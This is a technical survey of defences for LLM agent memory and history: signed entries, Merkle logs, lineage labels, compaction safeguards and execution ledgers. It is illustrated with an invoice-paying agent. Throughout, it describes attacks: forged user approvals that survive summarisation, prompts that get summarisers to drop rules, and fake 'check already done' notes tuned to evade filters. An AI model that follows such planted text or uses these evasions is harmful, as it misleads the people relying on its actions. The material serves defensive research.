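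Recording the session in each memory entry is most useful after an attack. Chen and colleagues, in their study of open agent systems, sketch a memory entry that links back to the user's request, the planning step and the tool call that led to it. If the company later learns that a session was compromised, it can find and quarantine everything the agent saved during that session.

How the host program joins the fields also matters. Suppose the note is "Hallam's account ends in 48" and comes from session 17. If the program puts the session number directly after the note, the text ends in "4817". The note "Hallam's account ends in 481" from session 7 produces the same text, and so the same tag. Someone with write access could move the digit and the check would still pass. Sharma's formula has this weakness as printed, but fixed-length session numbers would remove it.

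One remedy is to put the length of each field in front of it. With a for the author, s for the session, t for the time and c for the content, the tag becomes

τ = HMAC_K(label ‖ |a| ‖ a ‖ |s| ‖ s ‖ |t| ‖ t ‖ |c| ‖ c)

where |a| is the length of a, written in a fixed number of bytes, and the company and entry number follow the same pattern. The label states what kind of record this is, so nobody can reuse a tag made for a memory entry as, say, a payment approval. Saidi's design combines such labels with length prefixes and fixed-width fields. *MemLineage* instead uses a canonical encoding, in which each record has exactly one valid sequence of bytes.

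Even a time field covered by the signature needs careful checking. Leong's system rejected records older than 300 seconds but accepted one dated 600 seconds in the future because its calculated age was negative. Leong fixed this by rejecting any record dated more than five seconds ahead. Only someone with the signing key could have exploited the flaw. A 300-second limit also suits a message between two steps better than a memory, since the agent may need the note about Hallam for years.

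### One note from writing to rejection

In March, the invoice agent pays Hallam and proposes a note with the supplier's name and account number. The host program adds the author, company, session, time and entry number, computes the tag, and stores everything together. When a search finds the note in April, the host program recomputes the tag from the stored fields and passes the note to the model only if the two tags match. It should pass on the copy it checked, because a second read from the database could return something different.

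| What happens between March and April | Result in April |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces the account number | The tag doesn't match, and the host program drops the note |
| Someone adds a new note without the key | The host program finds no valid tag and drops it |
| Someone changes the author to the finance manager | The tag doesn't match, and the host program drops the note |
| Someone deletes a later note saying that Hallam has changed banks | Every remaining tag matches, and the agent uses the old account |
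| A fraudulent invoice leads the agent to write a false note | The tag matches, and the agent uses the fraudster's account |

Tests confirm the first two rows. In Sharma's experiments, tags reduced the success rate of malicious entries written directly to the database from 93–100% to zero, even for entries designed to pass text filters. The agent answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly with and without the check. Leong's system rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. A correct implementation with a secret key must reject a wrong tag, so a single failure would have indicated a bug. Leong notes that the result shows that the software works as designed, but not how it would fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

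### Noticing a missing note

The deleted note leaves no bad tag behind. To detect its absence, the host program needs a separate record of what it has written. *MemLineage* keeps one in a Merkle log, with one leaf for each entry:

leaf = SHA-256(entry number ‖ signature)

When the agent retrieves an entry, the host program verifies the signature and checks that the entry's leaf is in the log. The log check would catch an entry that someone had signed with a stolen key but never added to the log. It wouldn't catch the deletion, because a search returns only entries that still exist. To catch that, the host program has to go through the log and confirm that each leaf still has its entry in the database. Saidi similarly distinguishes between verifying the memories behind one answer and auditing the whole store.

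*Right to History* (2026), a design for recording agents' actions, also uses a Merkle tree, because with a plain hash chain an auditor would have to recompute every link to confirm that nobody had rewritten old entries. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes two remaining gaps. As with a hash chain, an auditor needs a recent root value to notice that someone has cut off the newest entries, and an auditor has nothing to check if an event never reached the log. The system in that paper therefore permits an action only after safely storing its record. If the same rule applied to memory, the agent could use a note only once it was in the log.

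Companies also need to delete memories for legitimate reasons, such as privacy requests. In *MemLineage*, the host program adds a marker to the log, called a tombstone, which names the deleted entry and gives the reason. An auditor can use the tombstone to tell an authorised deletion from an entry that has vanished. The original leaf stays, but since it is only a hash, the company should be able to erase the text itself.

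Saidi's design deletes entries only through a signed procedure that erases the whole memory. A correction is stored as a new version linked to the old one, and an unhelpful entry stays in memory but appears less often in search results. Keeping old entries preserves the evidence after an attack, but it would make it hard to meet a request to erase one person's data. In a follow-up, *MutMem-V2* (2026), a separate program verifies the signed records, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the database or the software that produced them.

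### Shared keys and separate signatures

All of Sharma's tags come from one secret key on the company's server. A valid tag shows that an entry came through the server's normal write path. If the entry includes an author's name, that name is only as reliable as the server that filled it in. This is enough when the same host program writes the entries and later checks them.

*MemLineage* and Saidi's design use Ed25519, a common digital signature scheme. *MemLineage* gives each author a key pair, so a hostile register plugin can sign only as itself. This helps most if the finance manager's key is on the manager's own device, where the host program can't reach it. *MemLineage* also refuses to add a second key under an existing name. Otherwise someone could attach their own key to the manager's name and appear to have written the manager's old entries.

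Speed hardly matters in the choice. According to Sharma, an HMAC check takes under a microsecond. Saidi measured a median of 4.9 milliseconds for a complete signed memory change, and a call to a language model usually takes far longer than either. Replacing the key can be more disruptive, because in Sharma's design it invalidates every older memory. An agent that pays some suppliers once a year would lose its notes on them unless the host program tagged those notes again.

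HMAC tags would be enough for the invoice agent's own notes. Approvals and changes to a supplier's details should carry the signature of the person who made them, since the company may later have to prove who that was.

### Signing instructions and history

Agents rely on more than memory entries, and *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) extends signing to the instructions an agent derives from a user's request and to the agent's running history.

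They call a signed instruction an authenticated prompt. It consists of the text, an identifier, the instruction it came from, a policy and a signature over all of these:

P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

When the agent turns "pay this month's invoices" into "look up Hallam in the register", the new instruction includes the previous instruction's signature and the text of the user's original request. The new instruction receives only the permissions that the previous instruction, the tool and the company all allow, and it inherits every prohibition. If the original request ruled out access to payroll data, text in an invoice cannot produce an instruction that restores that access.

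Authenticated context protects the history. Each history belongs to one user or agent and has a sequence number that rises with every step. After a tool call, the host program extends a hash chain:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

Here σ is the signature on the request that led to the call. If someone later edits the register's answer in the stored history, the chain no longer matches its latest value, provided the company keeps that value out of the attacker's reach. The host program also rejects any request with an old sequence number, which prevents someone from resending an earlier payment request.

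Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and an overhead of 1.8%. This is weak evidence, because the paper gives neither the number of attacks nor the number of harmless requests and leaves the full evaluation for later publication. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system builds on. Detecting one of the six categories, instructions that gradually drift away from the user's request, depends on a model's judgement rather than on cryptography. The chain's guarantee against later edits doesn't depend on these results, but it also covers a fraudulent invoice that enters the history through a properly signed call to the mail tool.

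### When the author is deceived

Saidi distinguishes integrity from truth: "A false claim can be correctly signed; a correct claim can later become obsolete." An attacker who works through the agent can therefore get false entries signed. In Sharma's tests, the server tagged the attacker's false entries because they came from a normal account, and the attacks succeeded in 93–100% of scenarios. Sharma adds a vote over several answers to deal with such entries. *MemLineage* tested signatures alone on six pairs of banking tasks, with an agent deliberately made vulnerable, and they stopped none of the attacks. Its design therefore also tracks which earlier entries influenced each new one.

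Saidi's experiments show the same limit and one way to reduce it. When the system ignored its own warnings about suspicious entries, false passages appeared among the top five search results for 94 of 100 targeted questions. When it took the warnings into account, false passages appeared for none of them. The warnings come from a detector that looks for several entries from one session with the same unusual opening, a pattern that a careful attacker could avoid. The signature on a warning shows only who issued it and that nobody has changed it.

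Leong measured how much a deceived author can do when a second check limits the agent's actions. A tool supplied a correctly signed record that asked the agent to delete files, and the host program held a permission covering only one folder. The agent deleted files inside that folder in 31 of 42 trials. In a rerun that allowed the models longer answers, the number rose to 36. All 83 attempts to delete something outside the folder failed. A rule that the invoice company may pay only registered accounts would limit the damage similarly, though a deceived agent could still pay Marlow Paper instead of Hallam.

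### Covering every channel

Signing memory entries also doesn't protect the agent's other inputs. In Leong's system, hostile text in a fake tool result bypassed the memory check because it wasn't a memory record. Leong gives no reliable success rate for this attack. In the October 2026 revision of the study, Leong disregards the figures from earlier comparisons because their logs are missing.

A separate experiment gives some idea of what wider coverage could achieve. Leong showed 37 models prewritten conversations containing hostile text, then repeated the test with unverified text replaced by a notice that verification had failed. The average attack success rate fell from 45.2% to 2.5%. Where the hostile text came from a memory or a tool result, none of the 10,245 responses carried out the attack after the replacement. Leong made the replacements without running a real check, so the experiment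 shows the benefit of removing such text but not how reliably software would identify it. Most of the remaining successes came from GPT-4o-mini, which still took the forbidden action every time in a task-queue scenario after the hostile entry was removed.

The invoice agent's host program would need to verify the source of every user message, tool result, message from another agent, summary and memory that reaches the model. If the supplier register signed its results, the host program could then detect a forged lookup result. But the mail tool would also correctly sign the fraudster's invoice, because the invoice did arrive by email. The host program therefore has to record that the text came from outside the company, and carry that record over to any note the agent writes from the invoice.

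## Tracking untrusted content through summaries and derived memories

Suppose the invoice agent reads the fraudster's letter in March and notes in its own words that Hallam has changed banks and that the company has confirmed it. The note has a valid signature, and a search for copied text finds nothing because the note repeats none of the letter's sentences. By April the letter may no longer be in the agent's history.

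*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often attacks succeed after an agent has rewritten the hostile text. In synthetic cases, attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time when Qwen2.5-14B had condensed the untrusted content into memories. In cases based on recorded agent runs, attacks succeeded 51.8% of the time despite a content filter.

### Compaction and the forged approval

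An agent without persistent memory has the same problem, because long sessions have to be compacted. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined how nine open-source coding agents summarise their history. In five, the host program joins all messages into a single string and prefixes each with a text label naming its author, but leaves any labels inside the messages unchanged. A web page that contains a fake user label therefore produces a line that looks exactly like one the user typed. The other four pass the messages on as separate records and store each author's role outside the text.

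Dabirsiaghi planted a line, falsely labeled as the user's, saying that the user had already approved running a setup script from the internet. Dabirsiaghi then ran each agent's own summary prompt 15 times, spread over three models. For pi, opencode and Aider, all 15 summaries attributed the approval to the user, as did 14 for OpenHands and 13 for Cline. None did for Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code or Continue, although their summaries often included the planted text as something the agent had read. In a separate test on pi, removing the fake label reduced the share of summaries that attributed the approval to the user from 87% to 6%.

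Ye and colleagues found that models often rely on a passage's style even when genuine role tags contradict it, but these results show that the tags can still help. In the five vulnerable agents, the host program discards the tags before passing the history to the summarising model, so even a model that followed tags perfectly would have none to use.

Session length did not affect whether the forged approval reached the summary. On pi, it did in every run, up to about 908,000 tokens. But the agent acted on the approval less often after a long session. When Dabirsiaghi gave the summary to an agent that could run commands, it ran the script in five of five runs after a session of 26,000 tokens and in two of five after 263,000. The results were the same with a genuine approval, and the agent never ran the script without any approval. The lower rate after long sessions therefore seems to reflect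 general caution about such commands rather than detection of the forgery, though five runs per condition is very few.

Dabirsiaghi also tested the complete pi program in live sessions. The agent inspected the script and refused to run it. After compaction, the user asked only what came next, and the agent ran the script in three of six sessions. In six matching sessions without the planted line, it ran the script once before compaction and never after. One summary from a successful attack kept the agent's security concerns but added that the user had now approved the command.

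A clearly recorded refusal is good protection. When Dabirsiaghi wrote a thorough inspection and refusal into the history, only one of 40 attacks led the agent to run the script, even though the forged approval reached the summary in 27 of the 30 runs that contained one. Some of these attacks also forged statements by the agent that it had checked the script. The summarising model could compare these with the tool results and sometimes rejected them, but it had no such way to check what a user had approved. An invoice agent that writes down why it distrusts an invoice leaves evidence that may later counter a forged approval.

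The script in these tests was harmless. In live tests, the agent never ran a version that stole credentials, even when its summary contained the false approval. That caution would probably help less with a payment to a regular supplier, because such a payment looks routine.

The host program can prevent forged labels by neutralising any role labels inside tool results, or by keeping the messages separate. Dabirsiaghi also tested using ordinary code to check the finished summary. If a statement attributed to the user resembles the untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote, the code marks it as unattributed. This caught 77% of false attributions and wrongly marked 2% of 324 legitimate statements. An attacker might evade the check by imitating the user's wording, but Dabirsiaghi did not test this. Warning the summarising model about injected text, as Gemini CLI does,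 prevented only about 13–25% of false attributions.

Summaries can also misattribute statements when there is no attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a Codex user whose summary recorded the assistant's plan as the user's authorisation. Codex keeps roles separate, so role separation evidently doesn't prevent every such error. The paper's remedy is to give the component that authorises actions every user message from the session, unabridged and in order, instead of a summary.

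### Rules that disappear

Compaction can also remove text that the agent still needs. Suppose the finance manager tells the agent at the start of a long session not to pay any supplier whose account number has changed this month. Forty invoices later, the summary lists the payments made and those still due but omits the rule.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested nine rules on seven models by following each rule with a request that would break it. One rule, for example, set a spending limit. The table shows how often the agents broke the rules:

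| What the agent had in its input | Share of runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of that history | 30% |
| A history that never contained the rule | 47% |
| A summary, with the rule added back word for word | 0% |

A single compaction thus undid almost two thirds of the rule's effect. A judge model checked whether the rule survived in a subset of the summaries, including some from attacks. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't.

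The loss mainly affected company-specific rules, which include most payment rules. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. In Chen's tests, compaction could remove rules in user messages, memories and tool results, but not those in the system prompt, which the host program kept out of compaction.

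The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that uses a cheaper model for compaction therefore needs to test that model too.

Violations rose to 78% after four rounds of compaction. In contrast, Dabirsiaghi's planted claims stayed in the summary through five rounds in every chain where they had entered it, probably because the false approval concerned unfinished work, whereas Chen's rules were irrelevant to the tasks in between.

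An attacker can make this loss more likely with text that asks the summarising model to leave out old policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke a rule when Chen used one fixed wording, but its violation rate was 65% when Chen tried several wordings and kept the most effective one, which presented the omission as a way to save space.

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores the rules outside the compacted history and reinserts them after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main tests, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. But violations rose to 17% when a message falsely attributed to the system's operator withdrew the rule. The figure was 10% when the pinned text included a statement that nothing in the conversation could override it. The finance manager's rule would be safer as code in the host program, like the graph of allowed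 calls described earlier, because it would apply even if the rule were missing from the model's context.

### A family tree for memories

*MemLineage* adds a record of influence to its signed memory entries, so that a warning about the fraudster's letter can stay attached to the letter's content in later sessions. The record is a graph whose nodes are memories. An edge runs from a parent p to a child c if p was in the model's input when the model wrote c, and its weight w(p,c), between 0 and 1, estimates how strongly p influenced c.

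Each entry has a trust label, in which higher numbers are less safe:

- 0: trusted, such as a request the user typed
- 1: derived from trusted entries
- 2: derived from untrusted entries
- 3: external, such as a letter or web page

A new entry inherits the least safe label among the parents whose influence exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p,c) > τ] · trust(p)

The term in square brackets turns into 1 if the weight is above τ and 0 otherwise. Suppose τ is 0.3 and three entries contributed to the note about Hallam: the letter (label 3, weight 0.8), the manager's request (label 0, weight 0.6) and an older note (label 1, weight 0.2). The calculation is

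trust(note) = max(1 · 3, 1 · 0, 0 · 1) = 3

so the note is as untrusted as the letter, even though the manager's request also influenced it. The entry's signature also covers the label. The agent may still use the note to answer a question. If it proposes a payment that relies on the note, the host program can block the call or ask the user.

*MemLineage* proves that the warning persists through any number of derivations, on one condition. Take a chain of entries p₀ → p₁ → … → pₖ in which every weight is above τ and p₀ has a label of at least 2. Then pₖ also has a label of at least 2. The proof is by induction on the length of the chain:

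1. If k = 0, the chain consists only of p₀, whose label is at least 2 by assumption.
2. Suppose the claim holds for the entry pₖ₋₁. The weight from pₖ₋₁ to pₖ is above τ, so the bracket equals 1 and pₖ₋₁ contributes its full label, at least 2, to the maximum. The label of pₖ therefore cannot be lower than 2.

The theorem's guarantee applies only if the host program records every link in the chain and estimates each one above the threshold, and the theorem does not ensure that the program will do this.

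### Losing the label by degrees

An agent may summarise a letter, later summarise that summary, and continue in this way for months. *MemLineage* examines a case in which the estimated influence falls at each step k according to

wₖ = 0.9 · 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

With an external document at the start of the chain, the labels develop as follows:

| Step | Weight | Label with τ = 0.1 | Label with τ = 0.3 | Label with τ = 0.5 |
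|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.216 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The weight at step five is about 0.216, so any threshold at or above that value removes the warning by then. A higher threshold gives weaker protection, though it may sound stricter. A test with only one summary would be misleading, since every threshold below 0.9 passes it.

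The weights themselves can come from three kinds of estimate:

| Estimate | How it sets the weight | What it requires | How *MemLineage* tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 1 for everything the agent had retrieved or received from a tool | Nothing extra | Used in the main simulation |
| Judge model | A second model scores each parent's influence | An extra model call for each new entry | Only with scripted scores |
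| Attention | Adds up the attention the model paid to each parent | Access to the model's internals | Not tested |

Presence is the safest choice because its weights never decline, but it also labels notes that the letter barely affected. A judge model could be more selective, though it has to read the hostile text to score it. *MemLineage* presents that text to the judge as data, limits each entry to 2,000 characters and considers at most 20 parents. The judge could therefore miss a hostile passage late in a long contract. Attention can't be used with a closed model.

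Another weakness is that *MemLineage* labels a new entry as trusted when no parent is above the threshold, on the reasoning that an untrusted ancestor shouldn't be assumed without evidence. This default is risky for a payment, because the entry is labeled trusted even if untrusted content influenced it and the influence went undetected.

*MemLineage* tested this default with three scripted attacks. The harmful action went through when the entry listed no parent, when an external parent had a weight of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3, and when the influence faded over five summaries. Stricter settings stopped all three attacks. One setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocked one of four legitimate test tasks, a reminder written directly by the user. An invoice company should probably accept these blocks and ask the manager to confirm such reminders.

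Strict settings don't help if the host program misses the untrusted parent but records a trusted one. *MemLineage*'s software automatically builds the list of parents from the agent's most recent retrieval. If the agent retrieves the letter, then searches for something else before writing its note, the list could omit the letter. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* cites a proof by Louck that no defence based on content or lineage is sound against laundering in general. For example, a trusted tool may repeat hostile text, or an attacker may plant several entries that seem to confirm one another. Louck therefore argues that the host program must fix an entry's origin when it writes the entry.

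### Evidence for the lineage check

The main simulation in *MemLineage* covers three types of attack:

| Attack | No protection | Signatures alone | Signatures and lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered writer adds a false entry | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| The agent saves a false entry under its own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises hostile text and saves the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

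Signatures alone stop one of the three types, and lineage stops the other two. But the simulation used fixed scripts instead of a language model and gave every parent a weight of 1, so it confirms that the software applies its rule correctly but not that it can estimate influence.

Small trials with real models also suggest that tracking lineage helps. An agent based on GPT-5.3-Codex read an external document, stored a summary, and used only that summary in a later session. Without protection, it carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials. With lineage tracking it never did, though the true rate could be as high as 16%. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the action in 2 of 10 trials without protection and in none with lineage tracking. GPT-5.2 never attempted it, even without protection.

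In the AgentDojo banking test mentioned earlier, lineage stopped all six attacks on a deliberately vulnerable agent, while signatures alone stopped none. With an ordinary agent, one of six attacks succeeded without lineage and none with it. However, AgentDojo's tasks don't extend across sessions, and the researchers supplied the source labels, so these runs test the final check on tool calls more than whether labels survive repeated summaries.

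Blocking a payment also doesn't complete the user's task. With simple refusals, the vulnerable agent completed only two of the six user tasks, the same number as without protection. When the host program replaced the attacker's account number or amount with a trusted value and tried again, the agent completed four. The trusted values came from the benchmark's correct answers, but a company would have to take them from its own records.

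### Keeping the text out of sight

*MemLineage* lets the acting model read untrusted memories and then estimates their influence. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, avoid the need for an estimate by hiding the text from that model, as CaMeL and FIDES do within a single task. PerMIT extends this to memories that last across sessions. The fraudster's letter would pass through it as follows:

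1. In March the host program stores the letter as untrusted. The acting model receives only a handle, which is a reference that reveals nothing about the content.
2. A separate reader model, which has no access to tools, summarises the letter. The host program stores the summary as untrusted too, and the acting model receives another handle.
3. In April the manager types a request to pay Hallam. The acting model asks its memory for Hallam's account number and again receives a handle. It would receive the same reply if the search had found nothing.
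4. The acting model calls the payment tool with this handle in the account field. The host program looks up the number and shows it to the manager, along with its source.
5. If the manager accepts, the host program makes the payment with exactly those digits and saves a confirmed copy for later payments. The original remains untrusted.

No weight can decrease in this design, because a summary of untrusted text is always untrusted. But the design still depends on the manager, who will pay the fraudster if they approve the number without checking the supplier register.

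Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first, Action Integrity, is that every value in a sensitive tool call is one that the user typed or explicitly accepted for that tool. Reasoning Integrity concerns the acting model's behaviour. Let D(ρ) be everything the host program displays in a run ρ, together with the decisions about it, and let B(ρ) be the acting model's observable behaviour. For two runs with the same starting state, user input, scheduling and random choices,

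D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⟹ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

even if the untrusted memories differ. Hidden text can therefore affect the model only by changing what the host program displays or what the user decides.

Jiang and colleagues checked the proofs for a single user with Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The proofs cover sessions of any length but assume that the host program labels data correctly by source, never changes stored entries and displays values faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that users mean what they approve. The guarantees don't cover leaks through timing. Lean verified a mathematical model of PerMIT, so an error in the deployed software could still break the guarantees. The proofs for shared memory and for parts of batch processing were written by hand and not checked in Lean.

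An approval in PerMIT covers a value and a tool, not a whole payment. Once the manager has accepted Hallam's account, the agent may use it again with a different amount or on another date. The one-time permissions in Santos-Grueiro's CXI would prevent an unauthorised repeat.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker's email enters the agent's memory and is meant to make the agent later send private data to the attacker. With a language model in the manager's role, no attack succeeded on any of the seven models tested. This is weaker evidence for the confirmation step than it seems, because the step had few attacks to block. When the researchers accepted every request on four of the models, at most 10% of attacks succeeded. They also did not search for attacks tailored to the model that gave the approvals.

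Those models wrongly rejected between 3% and 34% of legitimate requests, depending on which model acted and which one approved. These errors could greatly reduce the amount of work completed. With Kimi-K2.5 as the acting model and a small Qwen model giving approvals, PerMIT scored 50% on a combined measure of seven skills, compared with 90% when every approval decision was correct. The study did not measure how much time human users would spend on confirmations.

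### When almost everything carries a warning

The invoice agent works mostly with documents from outsiders, so if every note inherits the warnings on its sources, the label explosion described earlier becomes permanent.

One policy that Jiang and colleagues compared treats the whole session as untrusted once the agent has read outside text or retrieved a memory based on it, and then blocks all tools that send data out. With GPT-5.4 and a searchable memory, the policy lowered the average score on the seven skills from 99% to 67%. In every configuration, the score on at least one skill fell to zero.

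Even under this strict policy, two of 20 attacks succeeded with GLM-5 under each of two memory systems. Jiang and colleagues traced the failures to an email search tool that marked the session as untrusted in one component but not in the one that controlled outgoing mail. A system can therefore block much of the agent's useful work and still let an attack through because one tool failed to pass on its label.

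Checking the source of each value blocks fewer legitimate actions than judging the input as a whole. *MemLineage* scripted 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. A rule that judged the whole input blocked all 13. A rule that checked where each argument came from let the agent complete nine, some of them after replacing an attacker's value with a trusted one, and kept every attacker value out of the tool calls. Withholding stored memories altogether stopped all three simulated attacks but also prevented all four legitimate tasks in a related test.

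The firewall proposed in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* likewise limits what a labelled memory can authorise. The agent can still use a memory derived from outside content as background, but that memory can't by itself justify a purchase, a change of credentials or a deletion. A note about Hallam's new bank could prompt the invoice agent to check the supplier register, but the account number for the payment would have to come from the register. If the real Hallam has changed banks and the register is out of date, the payment has to wait until an employee confirms the change and updates the entry.

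## Checking remembered claims against a record of executed actions

An agent also keeps notes on its own work, and it may skip a step that is marked as finished in those notes. The invoice company might require the agent to confirm, through a paid service, that a supplier's bank account belongs to that supplier. Once the agent has confirmed Hallam's account, it can rely on its note next month and save the fee. An attacker can exploit this by planting a note about a check that nobody ran. The note looks harmless because it doesn't need to contain an instruction or an account number.

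### Notes about work that nobody did

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack FARMA. The attacker can write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin or a store that several agents share, but can't change the model or its system prompt, or watch the agent work. The attacker's notes imitate the dry style of the agent's own log and carry a false label naming the agent as their author. They state that an earlier stage has already completed a check, rather than telling the agent to skip it, which a simple keyword filter would catch.

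The attacker starts with three such notes and adds more over ten rounds, with each new note citing earlier ones as precedent. As the forged notes accumulate, a search is more likely to return one, and the agent has an apparent track record to rely on. The attack also defeats defences that discard whatever disagrees with the majority, because the forgeries become the majority.

The researchers tested three agents, with 50 trials per condition. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with a clean memory and unsafely on the same task after the attack. An agent that imports health records skipped validation after the attack in every trial on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. Those two agents had search results or product listings available when they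 decided, whereas the health-record agent had no information that contradicted the notes. An agent deciding whether to repeat an account check is in much the same position as the health-record agent.

### Scoring how a note reads

SENTINEL, the defence that Karamchandani and colleagues propose, examines notes before the agent stores or uses them. Four of its layers are simple filters for keywords and source labels. The fifth, called the Reasoning Guard, looks for five signs of forgery:

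- a decision log that comes from an outside or unknown source
- a reference to more earlier runs than the memory contains
- many phrases typical of forged logs
- a perfect record over a large number of runs
- an opening typical of forged logs

The guard scores each of the five signs from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by 0.2, and rejects the note if the sum exceeds 0.5. A note must therefore show at least three signs to be rejected. This adds less than a millisecond per note and requires no model call.

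SENTINEL reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on the health-record agent, from 52% to 6% on the question-answering agent, and from 48% to 0% on the shopping agent. It rejected none of 326 harmless notes. The reduction came from the Reasoning Guard. On the health-record agent, the attack succeeded every time without this layer and never succeeded when it was the only layer.

However, the researchers compiled the list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's own templates, so the test mainly shows that the guard recognises the texts it was built for. In a preliminary test, the guard gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the list and paraphrased.

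Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, automated that attacker by giving a language model the guard's list of signs and asking it for short notes that would convince the agent without showing any of those signs. The first note worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the fourth worked on Llama-3.1-8B. These notes were plain remarks that a source had been through the process before. A filter can hardly reject such remarks without also rejecting the agent's genuine notes.

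### A ledger that only trusted code can write

Proof-of-Execution Memory, or PoEM, doesn't read the notes at all. The host program keeps a separate execution ledger of the checks it has actually run, and it consults this ledger whenever the agent wants to skip one. The process has five steps:

1. Trusted code in the host program runs a required check. The same code then appends an event to the ledger, and nothing else may write there.
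2. The event contains the action aᵢ (which check), the subject xᵢ (what it concerned) and the step number sᵢ. The code computes a tag from these, the previous event's tag and a secret key k:

 mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ, xᵢ, sᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

The first event uses a fixed starting value in place of the previous tag. In a later task, the agent retrieves its notes and proposes to skip check S for subject x. The host program recomputes all the tags and refuses the skip if any of them doesn't match. If they all match, it looks for an event with aᵢ = S and xᵢ = x. It allows the skip if it finds one and otherwise runs the check.

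In March the host program confirms the ownership of Hallam's account and appends an event for it to the ledger. In April the agent finds its note about this and proposes to skip the check. The tags match and the ledger contains the event, so the company saves the fee. A hostile plugin has also stored a note that the agent confirmed Marlow Paper's account in spring. The agent believes it and proposes to skip that check too, but the ledger contains no event for Marlow, so the host program runs the check. If the bank names a different owner, the agent doesn't pay. Rewording the note wouldn't help the plugin, because the host program never compares the note with anything.

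### The two defences compared

Rahman and Kim rebuilt the three kinds of agent and tested the reworded forgeries on three models. The table shows how many of 300 attacks succeeded:

| Model | No defence | SENTINEL | PoEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 295 | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 294 | 297 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 133 | 133 | 0 |

The slightly higher numbers under SENTINEL for the two GPT models are within the random variation between runs. Without a defence, all 180 forgeries in the original style succeeded against each model, and both defences stopped all of them.

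PoEM's zeros follow from its design, since the host program runs the check whenever it finds no event. They confirm that the software works, but its security depends on the assumption that attackers can't write to the ledger or obtain its key. Rahman and Kim also tried three attacks on PoEM itself: adding an event without the key, relying on a genuine event about a different subject, and describing a source as exempt from checks. All three failed, but the first two succeeded against a simplified version that ignored the tags and the subject, so PoEM needs to check both.

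Signatures on the notes gave no protection in this comparison, because the attacker controlled a plugin with write permission and the host program accepted any authorised signature. A stricter host program could accept reports of finished checks only if they were signed with the agent's own key. That would stop the plugin, but it would not stop a deceived agent from signing a false report, which is a limit of signed memories generally.

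Running every check every time also stopped all attacks. Rahman and Kim call this option "entirely useless" because it never lets the agent skip anything, but it's the better choice for quick, inexpensive checks. For example, the invoice agent can look up the supplier register before every payment without needing a ledger. A ledger is worth having for checks that are slow or expensive, like the bank's paid service.

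The ledger itself adds little delay. PoEM's check took 1.46 milliseconds for 1,000 events, compared with about 1.2 seconds for one model call. The time grows with the ledger, to about 150 milliseconds for 100,000 events, but a host program could avoid rechecking the whole chain by recording how far it has verified.

### Why the false-positive rates differ

Rahman and Kim report that SENTINEL wrongly interfered with 33% of legitimate operations in their main tests and 50% in a port to LangChain, a widely used agent framework. Karamchandani and colleagues found no false positives in the original 326 notes, of which 26 were written or selected by hand and 300 were captured from agents with clean memories. Both results can be right because the studies tested different notes. Rahman and Kim wrote genuine notes in three styles, and SENTINEL rejected one style, a formal audit log worded like a forgery,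 which accounts for the 33%. The LangChain test was much smaller, with three trials per condition.

The two studies also count different things. The original figure is the share of notes that SENTINEL rejected, while the later one is the share of justified skips that the agent lost. When SENTINEL drops a genuine note, the agent typically repeats a check it could have skipped. Rahman and Kim also used their own reproduction of the Reasoning Guard, which may behave differently from the original. A company can't assume either rate applies to its own agent, because the rate depends on how many of the agent's notes read like audit logs. PoEM allowed every justified skip in the main tests because it never interferes when a matching event exists.

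### Whether stronger models are easier to fool

Reworded forgeries succeeded in 98–100% of trials on the two GPT models but only 44% on Llama-3.1-8B. Rahman and Kim call this a capability paradox, in which a stronger model infers from a hint that a check has already happened and acts on it, while a weaker one misses the hint. They conclude that the threat grows as models improve.

Three models are too few to support that conclusion, and all three are old. They come from two companies, so the difference may reflect training rather than capability. The forgeries also worked about equally well on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-4o-mini is smaller.

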